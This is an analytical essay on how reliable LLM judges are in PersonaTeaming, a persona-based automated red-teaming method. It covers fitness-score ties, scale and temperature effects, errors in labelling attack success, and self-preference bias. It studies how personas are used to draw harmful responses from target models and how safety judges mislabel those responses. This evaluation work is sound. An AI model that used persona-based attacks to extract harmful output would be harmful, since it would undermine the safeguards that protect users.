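However, accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. If fitness ratings are similarly uneven, a judge that does well on seed prompts about fraud might be useless on prompts about medical advice, and an overall average would hide the difference.

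Persona ratings are also likely to be less accurate than these forecasts. Bansal and colleagues gave the models the current program, its score and the exact change to the code, whereas PersonaTeaming's judge is given neither earlier results nor the mutation. They also requested changes that would make the program worse in half of the cases, which spread the outcomes widely. PersonaTeaming's generator is meant to make every expert effective, so the differences between candidates may be small, and the forecasters were worst at predicting the direction of small changes. However, the current frontier models in that study are far stronger than PersonaTeaming's judge, GPT-4o, so replacing the judge would probably improve the ratings. The three strongest models also did better with more reasoning, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 to 0.49.

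Models did worse in *SciPredict* (2026), which asked them to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. They were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. If persona judges have the same weakness, a tester can't get more accurate predictions by acting only on very high or very low fitness scores.

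### The pull towards caricature

Stereotyped personas are full of obvious cues, so a judge that relies on such cues may rate them above more believable ones. Given a seed prompt about a confusing ticket machine, it might rate a forgetful grandmother above one who spent her career as an engineer, although both could find the machine confusing. No published test shows whether fitness scores have this bias.

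Deng and colleagues warn of "a real risk that a persona degenerates into a caricature", and of treating marginalised groups as convenient tools for attack. They say personas with demographic details are meant to check whether a model's safety behaviour is equally reliable for different kinds of people. They recommend describing a persona's circumstances instead of supposed group traits, and reporting the personas that failed to draw harmful responses as well as those that succeeded.

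A fitness filter works against that purpose, because an audit of equal treatment needs every group, including those whose personas seem unlikely to succeed. If the judge rates personas from one religious group as better suited to prompts about violence, the system will use that group more often in those tests and record more successful attacks with its personas. Someone reading the results could easily mistake the judge's bias for a finding about the group or the target.

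Deng and colleagues argue that a persona's stated motives and skills raise the attack success rate, while demographic and everyday details mainly add variety. If they are right, demographic labels shouldn't raise a persona's fitness rating. But their expert and everyday-user personas differ in motives, skills and demographic detail at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects. A tester could check whether a judge is influenced by these labels by changing only the age, ethnicity or religion in a description and having the judge score both versions. A consistent difference would show that the label itself affects the rating.

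### Checking one model's ratings against another's labels

Even a careful comparison of predicted and realised fitness can mislead if a model also judges which attacks succeeded, as GPT-4o does in PersonaTeaming. Suppose GPT-4o rates sinister-sounding personas too highly and also too often labels responses unsafe when the conversation sounds sinister. The fitness scores will then correlate with the measured ASR even if those personas are no more effective than others.

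For example, suppose a gentle persona and a sinister one each have a true success rate of 10%, and the labelling model catches 90% of the unsafe responses to both. If it wrongly flags 5% of the safe responses to the gentle persona and 20% of those to the sinister one, their measured ASRs will be 13.5% and 27%. The sinister persona will appear twice as effective, and a judge that gave it a higher fitness score will appear to have predicted this correctly.

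A judge's overall accuracy doesn't rule out such a distortion. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two target models have the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge correctly labels 80% of each model's responses. The measured ASRs still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. A comparison of two personas could be distorted in the same way.

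Suspicious wording misleads some labelling systems. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 responses from Llama-3 that their human annotator had not counted as successful attacks. Thirty-two of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool assesses only the response, and a refusal can still contain words such as "bomb". In the same study, GPT-4o with explicit criteria for harm in its instructions agreed with the annotator much more closely than the moderation tool did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 compared with 0.21 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

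GPT-4o still makes mistakes on harder material. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two human raters labelled 240 responses and agreed on a final label for each. They judged 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful, and GPT-4o gave the same label for 103 of those (78%). The sample was chosen to include many responses on which automatic judges had disagreed, so GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary responses is probably higher.

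*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for four specialised safety judges. Their accuracy was only slightly better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This sample was also hard, because the humans labelled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result is therefore weak evidence of the judges' accuracy over a whole run, but it shows that they are poor at catching one another's false alarms. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured ASR had the lowest after a correction for false alarms. That attack generates many responses and keeps the one most likely to count as harmful, so it also tends to select responses that the judge wrongly flags. A tester who keeps the personas with the highest measured ASR similarly risks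 selecting for the judge's mistakes.

Labelling errors can also make the ASR too low. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), an automatic judge agreed with human experts on 234 of 270 responses. It missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones, so the study treats its ASRs as lower bounds. But about 72% of that sample was harmful, which left few safe responses to flag wrongly. The reported figures imply that the judge mislabelled about 13% of each group. With the same error rates and a true ASR of 15%, which is closer to the range in PersonaTeaming, the measured ASR would be about 24%.

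Using a different model to label the responses would remove only the errors that the two models don't share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of all responses in the balanced set but on only 17% of those that every other judge got wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the second figure would also have been about 54%. A correlation between fitness scores and model-labelled ASR is therefore weak evidence of validity until humans have checked a sample of the labels for each persona.

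## Ties, scale effects and unstable scores on a 0 to 1 rating

A judge model might correctly identify which personas work and still be a poor filter, because PersonaTeaming uses only the two numbers it returns. The outcome depends on the tie rule when the numbers are equal, and on chance when they change from one call to the next. No published study has measured either problem for persona ratings. The evidence comes from judges that rate answers, essays and summaries, so applying it to personas is an inference.

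### Range, permitted values and values in use

A 0 to 1 scale could permit two values (0 and 1), 11 values (one decimal place) or 101 values (two decimal places). PersonaTeaming's scoring prompt doesn't limit decimal places, so the judge can answer 0.8137. The frequency of ties depends on how many values the judge actually uses and how often it uses each one.

Judges tend to use far fewer values than the scale allows. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different scores. When two answers to the same prompt were of broadly similar quality, GPT-5 gave them the same score 66.5% of the time, although the reference scores tied in only 16.1% of pairs.

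Allowing more values doesn't necessarily reduce ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o, the model PersonaTeaming uses as its judge. They had it score the two answers in each pair separately, without reasoning first, and took its most likely score for each. The two scores tied in 17% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9 and in 20% on a scale from 1 to 99. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, moving to the wider scale cut ties from 35% to 24%.

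GPT-4o's tie rate on personas could be higher or lower than this. A candidate written for the current seed prompt should be easy to tell apart from a persona left over from another subject, but two personas that both suit the prompt would be harder to separate.

### How ties let candidates through

Imagine a judge with no idea which personas are any good. Whatever persona it reads, it answers 0.7 in 10% of cases, 0.8 in 50% and 0.9 in 40%. Two independent ratings from this judge tie with probability

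0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.42.

The candidate persona ties in 42% of contests and scores higher in half of the other 58%. PersonaTeaming accepts the candidate when there is a tie, so it accepts the candidate in 0.42 + 0.58/2 = 71% of contests. If it required a strictly higher score, it would accept the candidate in only 29% of contests with the same meaningless ratings.

More generally, if an uninformative judge gives each score *k* with probability *p(k)*, the tie rate is *T* = Σ *p(k)*², and the candidate wins (1 + *T*)/2 of contests when ties go to it. A judge that used 101 values equally often would accept about half of candidates, while one that gave 0.8 in 90% of cases and 0.9 in the rest would accept 91%. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the candidates were better than the personas they replaced.

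Ties also make a judge less useful when it is more accurate than chance. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 rated the better answer higher in 67.6% of the pairs it didn't tie. If a persona judge had the same tie rate and accuracy, and tied equally often whichever persona was better, PersonaTeaming would accept 89% of the candidates that were better than the current persona and 77% of those that were worse.

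Deng and colleagues (2026) say that in practice the tie rule keeps the system from settling on one high scorer. That could only be true if ties were fairly common, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

### Changing only the scale

A 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 ought to mean the same thing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested whether judges treat them that way. They kept the answers, the criteria and the rest of the prompt fixed, and changed only the scale, using 13 designs that ranged from the ordinary 0 to 5 to oddities such as 0.74 to 1.48. To compare the results, they converted every score to a common 0 to 100 scale:

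normalised score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. The judge returned only a number, as in PersonaTeaming. The table shows how often changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–1 changed a score.

| Benchmark | Material | Moved by more than 10 points | Moved by more than 20 points |
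|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arena-Hard | Difficult chatbot requests | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 9.0% | 2.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| WritingBench | Writing tasks | 18.7% | 6.7% |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | 18.8% | 8.6% |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 20.8% | 3.3% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 20.8% | 2.9% |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 28.1% | 15.2% |

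The average score on each benchmark fell by only 0.5 to 4.4 points, so the averages alone don't show most of the movement. Rounding to the nearest whole number on the 0–5 scale can't easily explain this movement, because it changes a score by at most 10 points.

These figures measure disagreement between two scales, and neither scale is known to be correct. When a score moved, the 0–1 score may have been the more accurate one. Kim and colleagues also don't report a second run on the 0–5 scale, so some scores might have moved even if the scale had stayed the same.

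Averaged over the 12 alternatives to the 0–5 scale, scores moved by more than 10 points in 19.9% of cases on tasks that call for judgement and 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Persona fitness has no checkable answer, so it probably belongs with the judgement tasks, which were more sensitive to the scale. Arena-Hard was an exception among the judgement tasks, at 9.9%, perhaps because GPT-5-mini gave nearly all of its own answers there close to full marks.

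### Favoured numbers

Much of the shift in scores came from the judge's tendency to give certain numbers. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which normalises to 80 out of 100, so many answers that would have got full marks on an ordinary scale lost 20 points. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 shifted scores far less, because 2.0, another number the judge tends to give, is almost at the top.

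A fitness score shouldn't have that mismatch, because 0 and 1 are both round numbers. But a judge that overuses certain scores will still produce ties. If it gave one score to 78.9% of personas regardless of quality, two personas would both get that score 62% of the time.

Score stability also depends on the judge. Kim and colleagues compared 17 judges on the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, using mathematics and science questions. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 25.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger models were generally steadier, though the smallest of three Qwen3 models was steadier than the largest. GPT-4o was not among the 17.

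Judges also differ in how much of a scale they use. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for mathematical solutions across a 1–10 scale, while two Qwen3 models gave most solutions scores near 10. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change PersonaTeaming's acceptance rate even if its prompt and personas stayed the same.

Defining the highest and lowest scores is a partial remedy. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one and an intermediate score to the rest. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, this cut the share of large movements from 64.8% to 3.2% on MATH-500, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard. Listing the permitted scores helped less, cutting the share to 25.4% on MATH-500 and 93.7% on Arena-Hard.

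Deng and colleagues already define both ends of the scale in PersonaTeaming's prompt. Although a judge can tell when a mathematical answer is fully correct, nothing in the prompt describes a perfectly suitable persona, so I expect defining the endpoints to help persona ratings about as little as it helped on Arena-Hard.

Kim and colleagues also ranked eight models by average score on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, and the order was the same on all six scales they compared, which didn't include 0–1. But each average covered 500 answers, while PersonaTeaming compares two individual scores. Kim and colleagues don't report how often the order of two individual answers reversed, which would matter most for PersonaTeaming.

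### Which scale agrees best with people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared rating scales by how closely models agreed with people. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items included chatbot answers, summaries, moral choices and possibly toxic statements. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely raters could score.

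Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance).

Rater variance comes from some raters being more generous than others, and error variance is whatever remains. An ICC of 1 means all raters gave each item the same score.

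The ICC is stricter than an ordinary correlation. If one judge gives three personas 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and another gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation between the judges is 1. The item variance is 0.01, the rater variance is 0.02 and the error variance is zero, so the ICC is 0.01/0.03, or 0.33. Yet both judges would pick the same persona from any pair, so a low ICC can be harmless for PersonaTeaming, which only compares scores from the same judge.

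The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. GPT-4o alone followed the same order, with 0.816, 0.810 and 0.760. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is tiny for 150 items, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The drop for 0–10 is larger, but on chatbot answers from MT-Bench that scale gave the closest agreement with human scores.

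Li and colleagues didn't test a 0–1 scale, so their results give a reason to test 0–5 for persona ratings but no direct evidence that 0–1 is worse. If fractions are allowed, a 0–1 scale is a 0–5 scale divided by five, but Kim and colleagues' results show that a judge may not treat the two as equivalent.

The pooled figures also obscure large differences between tasks. On the 0–5 scale, the ICC among the six models was 0.944 over all items, but 0.632 on chatbot answers and 0.573 on summaries. These appear to be reliabilities for the average of six models. If so, a single model's reliability would be only about 0.22 on chatbot answers and 0.18 on summaries, compared with 0.43 and 0.53 for a single human. Judging a persona's suitability is probably more like judging a summary than like recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing, a task on which the models agreed almost perfectly, so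 different judge models could easily give the same persona quite different fitness scores.

### Ten ratings of the same response

The same judge model can also give the same response different scores when it rates it more than once. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 prompts, each with one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. Twelve judge models rated each response ten times on a 1–5 scale and ten times on a 1–10 scale, at temperature 0.7.

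Girrbach and colleagues then checked how often a judge's rating matched its most common rating across ten runs. The steadiest judges, including Qwen2.5-70B and Selene-70B, matched it 70–80% of the time, while the least steady, such as Llama-8B and Prometheus-7B, matched it 40–50% of the time. Each judge wrote feedback before its score, so some of the variation may come from feedback that differed between runs. PersonaTeaming's judge writes no feedback, so its scores could be steadier.

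Even the better figure would often let the weaker persona win a close contest. Suppose a judge usually rates the current persona 0.8 and the candidate 0.7, but gives each of them the other's usual score 25% of the time. Because ties go to the candidate, it wins whenever it gets 0.8 (25%) and also when both get 0.7 (0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%). The weaker persona therefore wins 44% of contests. A larger gap between the usual scores would make this rarer.

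The scores were also crowded near the top. On the 1–10 scale, preferred responses often averaged above 8, and Qwen2.5 and Selene gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. A judge that sees each response on its own rates most of them highly. Persona scores could cluster in the same way, particularly because PersonaTeaming has a model write each candidate to suit the seed prompt.

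Crowding produces ties, and the ties make accuracy hard to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues report a strict accuracy, which counts a judgement as correct only if the preferred response scored higher, and a lenient one, which also counts ties as correct. For Llama-70B on the 1–5 scale, these were 50.1% and 92.6%. The difference between them is the tie rate, and whatever the lenient figure leaves out is the share of pairs the judge got the wrong way round:

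| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama-70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The wider scale reduced ties for both judges but made only one of them more useful. Llama-70B's tie rate fell by 15.4 points, and 11.1 of those points became correct choices. InternLM2.5-20B's fell by 35.2 points, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect choices, so it had broken its ties more or less at random. A developer who sees fewer ties after changing PersonaTeaming's scale should therefore check whether the new choices are better than chance.

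### How much of the instability comes from temperature

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks its next token (a word or piece of a word). At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token. Suppose a judge gives a 60% probability to the answer 0.8 and 40% to 0.9. At temperature 1 it returns 0.8 about 60% of the time and 0.9 about 40% of the time, while at temperature 0 it returns 0.8 every time.

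Repeatability depends heavily on temperature. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which judges repeated the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge rated 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between its average scores and the intended order of the responses hardly changed, so the extra randomness mostly affected individual scores.

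*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, attributed 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores to setting the temperature at 0.7, depending on the judge. Scores can still vary at temperature 0, which *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) attributes to how providers batch requests and route them through different parts of a model.

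Deng and colleagues' description of the scoring step doesn't give a temperature. If they used one above 0, setting it to 0 would be an easy way to make the scores more stable, but it wouldn't make them more accurate. At temperature 0, a persona that the judge rates 0.8 with 51% probability and 0.9 with 49% would always get 0.8, as would one that it rates 0.8 with 99% probability. The identical scores would hide a difference that might have helped to choose between the two personas.

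### Weighting scores by their probability

That hidden difference is available to anyone who can read the model's token probabilities. Girrbach and colleagues' main remedy uses them to calculate an average:

weighted score = Σ *k* × *P(k)*,

where *k* is each possible score and *P(k)* is the probability that the judge's next token is *k*. If the model gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores, the developer can rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.

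For example, suppose a judge gives two personas these probabilities:

| Persona | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retired baker | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Pastry student | 35% | 60% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.77 |

An ordinary rating at temperature 0 would give the two personas the same score, and whichever one was the candidate would win the tie. The weighted score is higher for the baker. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues more generally that taking only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution, so two different distributions can produce the same score.

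The method worked well for some judges and badly for others. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often each judge preferred the right response, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties in the ordinary ratings broken at random:

| Judge | Ordinary 1–10 rating | Weighted score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Selene-1-70B | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.71 |
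| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Prometheus-7B | 0.66 | 0.00 |

Girrbach and colleagues write that weighted scores consistently match or exceed ordinary ones, but that is true of only three of these seven judges. They attribute Qwen3-14B's poor result to badly calibrated token probabilities. Prometheus, which was trained specifically for judging, didn't follow the prompt to give only a number. The ordinary ratings also came after written feedback and the weighted ones did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

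The pattern was similar when the judges ranked responses from 22 models to the same prompt. Weighting raised Llama-3.3-70B's rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking from 0.30 to 0.45, but lowered Qwen3-14B's from 0.40 to −0.15. Asking a yes-or-no question and using the probability of "yes" worked better for the Qwen3 models, and raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80. But those probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 and matched graded ratings less well.

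Wang and colleagues' results are more relevant to PersonaTeaming because they tested GPT-4o and kept the prompt the same. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately without reasoning first, using the weighted score instead of the most likely one raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% on RewardBench and from 80.5% to 83.2% on MT-Bench. Ties can explain nearly all of the RewardBench gain. The most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, each counted as half right, and the weighted score chose correctly in 72% of those pairs. That alone would add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 percentage points.

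Reasoning before the score made the probabilities less informative. On RewardBench, it narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 on a 0–1 scale, because the explanation had largely determined the score. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.1% using the most likely score and 87.4% using the weighted score. PersonaTeaming's number-only prompt is therefore well suited to weighted scores.

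A score such as 0.85 usually takes several tokens, and the first is nearly always "0", so the probabilities for that token alone give little information about the score. It is simpler to ask for a whole number from 0 to 10 and divide by ten. Some providers also limit access to token probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which can include all 11 scores on a 0–10 scale but not all 101 on a 0–100 scale.

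Weighted scores would also make the tie rule almost irrelevant, since two scores would rarely be equal. A judge with no information would then accept about half of the candidates. But a difference between 0.801 and 0.802 may mean nothing, and PersonaTeaming would treat it the same as a difference between 0.2 and 0.9. A developer would need to compare the choices with measured attack results to find out how large a difference matters.

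### What averaging can fix

A developer without access to token probabilities can ask for several ratings and average them. If the judge returns only a number and the developer samples at temperature 1, the average of many ratings approaches the weighted score. Averaging helps little at temperature 0, because the ratings will mostly be the same.

Averaging *m* independent ratings divides the standard deviation of the random error by √*m*. Suppose the errors in a judge's single ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its long-run averages for two personas are 0.05 apart. One rating of each persona then ranks them in the same order as the long-run averages 64% of the time. Averaging five ratings of each raises this to 79%, and averaging 20 raises it to about 94%.

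But the judge's preferred order may be wrong. Landesberg had a judge rate each of four responses five times for 500 prompts. Averaging the five ratings cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the judge's choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation that repeated only the ratings of the top two responses, and only when they were close, accuracy reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

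Averaging doesn't reduce errors that recur in every rating. In the physics study, DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error was about 0.11 when marking against a correct solution and about 0.36 when marking against a false one. Both figures stayed almost the same at every temperature. The essay audit found that judges gave precise scores that were wrong in ways specific to each judge, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". If a persona judge overrates job titles that echo the seed prompt, averaging 20 ratings will reproduce the same overestimate more precisely.

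## Self-preference when the judge also writes the personas

Averaging repeated ratings also doesn't remove errors that depend on who wrote the text, such as self-preference, a judge model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. In PersonaTeaming, GPT-4o is the judge and probably also writes the candidate personas, so self-preference could affect contests between personas by different authors. In most contests, though, one model probably wrote both personas, so the bias would not favour either.

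### Telling bias from better text

Self-preference is easy to confuse with three other behaviours. A model may recognise which of two texts it wrote without scoring its own any higher. It may favour text from its whole family, meaning models from the same developer or line, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Or it may correctly score its own text higher because that text is better.

Ruling out a real difference in quality takes an independent measure, such as human ratings on the same scale:

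self-preference = (*J*own − *J*other) − (*Q*own − *Q*other),

where *J* is the judge's average score and *Q* is the independent average. Suppose a judge gives its own personas 0.85 on average and handwritten ones 0.75, while human raters give them 0.80 and 0.76. The judge's gap is 0.10, of which 0.04 is real, so the self-preference is 0.06. A judge that is generous to everyone raises both of its averages equally, which leaves the result unchanged.

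*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. It measures self-preference as the share of wins a judge gives its own answers minus the share a gold standard gives them. The gold standard is the combined verdict of three other models, which agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs. In one test against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins, Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the gold standard gave Qwen 54.5%. Measured against the gold standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested bias in its own favour.

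By this measure, small models were much more biased than large ones, with a self-preference of 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues recommend larger models as judges. However, small models would show the same pattern if they couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. If a weak model deserves to win 8% of its contests but picks winners at random, it will award itself 50%, and its measured self-preference will be 42 points even though it doesn't prefer its own answers.

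Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation. They took contests that the judge's own answer should lose, and replaced that answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two results counts as self-preference. They reused Chen and colleagues' data for several Qwen2.5 judges:

| Judge | Chance of choosing its own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer |
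|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were guessing. Larger judges made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own outputs. Across reruns of four earlier experiments, totalling 37,448 pairs, judges' general uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference the original method would have reported.

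The remainder matters more for PersonaTeaming than its size suggests, because it occurs mostly in capable judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) similarly found that stronger models favour their own answers more than weaker models do when those answers are wrong. GPT-4o is stronger than any judge in the table, so the reassuring results for small models don't carry over to it.

### Newer models lean both ways

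Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided differences in quality by using only pairs of roughly equal answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that didn't. Its bias was

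β = ρ(own) − ρ(others),

where ρ(own) is how often it chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and ρ(others) is how often it chose a designated answer by another model.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, meaning it tended to choose other models' answers over its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to zero, so it is not safe to assume that any particular judge prefers its own answers.

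The subtraction doesn't remove every difference in taste. A judge that likes long answers and also writes them will have a positive β even if it would like the same answer just as much from another model. This hardly matters for a persona filter, because a persona in the judge's own style would get a higher rating either way.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the material being judged. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events and settings, from 200 ready-made ones. All ten then rated each of the 300 selections on its own, from 1 to 7, on four qualities. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

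Seven judges rated their own selections higher on average, Kimi K2.6 by 1.09 points. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average advantage was 0.18 points, about the same as before. It fell to 0.003 only when they also excluded two judges that hardly distinguished between selections. For each quality, at least 81% of these judges' ratings were one of two neighbouring scores.

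Labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not that was true. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the first label, by an average of 0.43 points. A proportional shift on a fitness scale from 0 to 1 would be 0.07. In a follow-up with research proposals, the first label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 but slightly lowered feasibility ratings.

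PersonaTeaming's judge gets no label saying who wrote the persona. Asking the model to rate a persona in the same conversation where it wrote that persona would in effect add one.

### Single ratings and model families

Most measurements of self-preference come from pairwise comparisons, while a fitness score is a rating of one persona on its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, come closest to that setting. Their judges read one answer at a time and decided whether it met specific criteria, such as passing a certain test of a program. For two of the three benchmarks, a program could check each verdict. Pombal and colleagues calculated

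ratio = wrong passes for the judge's own answers / wrong passes for unrelated models' answers,

where each figure is a share of the criteria that the answers really failed. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On instruction-following tasks, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tasks, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but this is a ratio between small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. The ratio was still 7 or more in three of four groups of answers that were similarly hard to judge, so it isn't explained only by GPT-5's mistakes being harder to spot.

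The results for medical answers are easier to apply to persona ratings, because many of the criteria were matters of opinion and Pombal and colleagues converted the verdicts into a score out of 100. Relative to its usual leniency, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B overrated its own by 10.9. The other ten judges had biases within 3 points of zero. The reference was a majority vote of five judges from the same families, which probably hides some of the bias. Still, the results suggest that self-preference in single ratings is often only a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1. On the instruction-following tasks, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics or direct ratings.

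A judge can also favour answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of families, for 9,312 judgements in total. No judge saw its own answers. Comparing the credit a judge gives its own family with the credit it gives the others mostly measures answer quality. The Qwen judge favoured Qwen answers by 16 percentage points and the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi, but Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

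Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

family preference = credit from the family's own judge − average credit from the other judges.

Judges from all four model families favored answers from their own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Controlling for human verdicts on quality did not reduce this preference. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the available credit, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge showed the same 7.6-point bias, giving Yi answers 49.7% compared with 42.1% from the others. A developer who has GPT-4o-mini write personas and GPT-4o rate them may therefore still have some of this bias in the ratings.

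### Recognition or familiarity

Two explanations for self-preference date from 2024. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models which were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. Koki Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so on this account it could favour that writing without recognising it.

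Pombal and colleagues tested both self-recognition and predictability as explanations. On programming tasks, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. When they compared only the most predictable answers, the ratio was still 1.48, so predictability can't explain all of the effect. Awuni and colleagues found that predictability played a larger role. Judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. That doesn't prove predictability caused the preference, because a taste shared within a family could make a text both easier to predict and more appealing.

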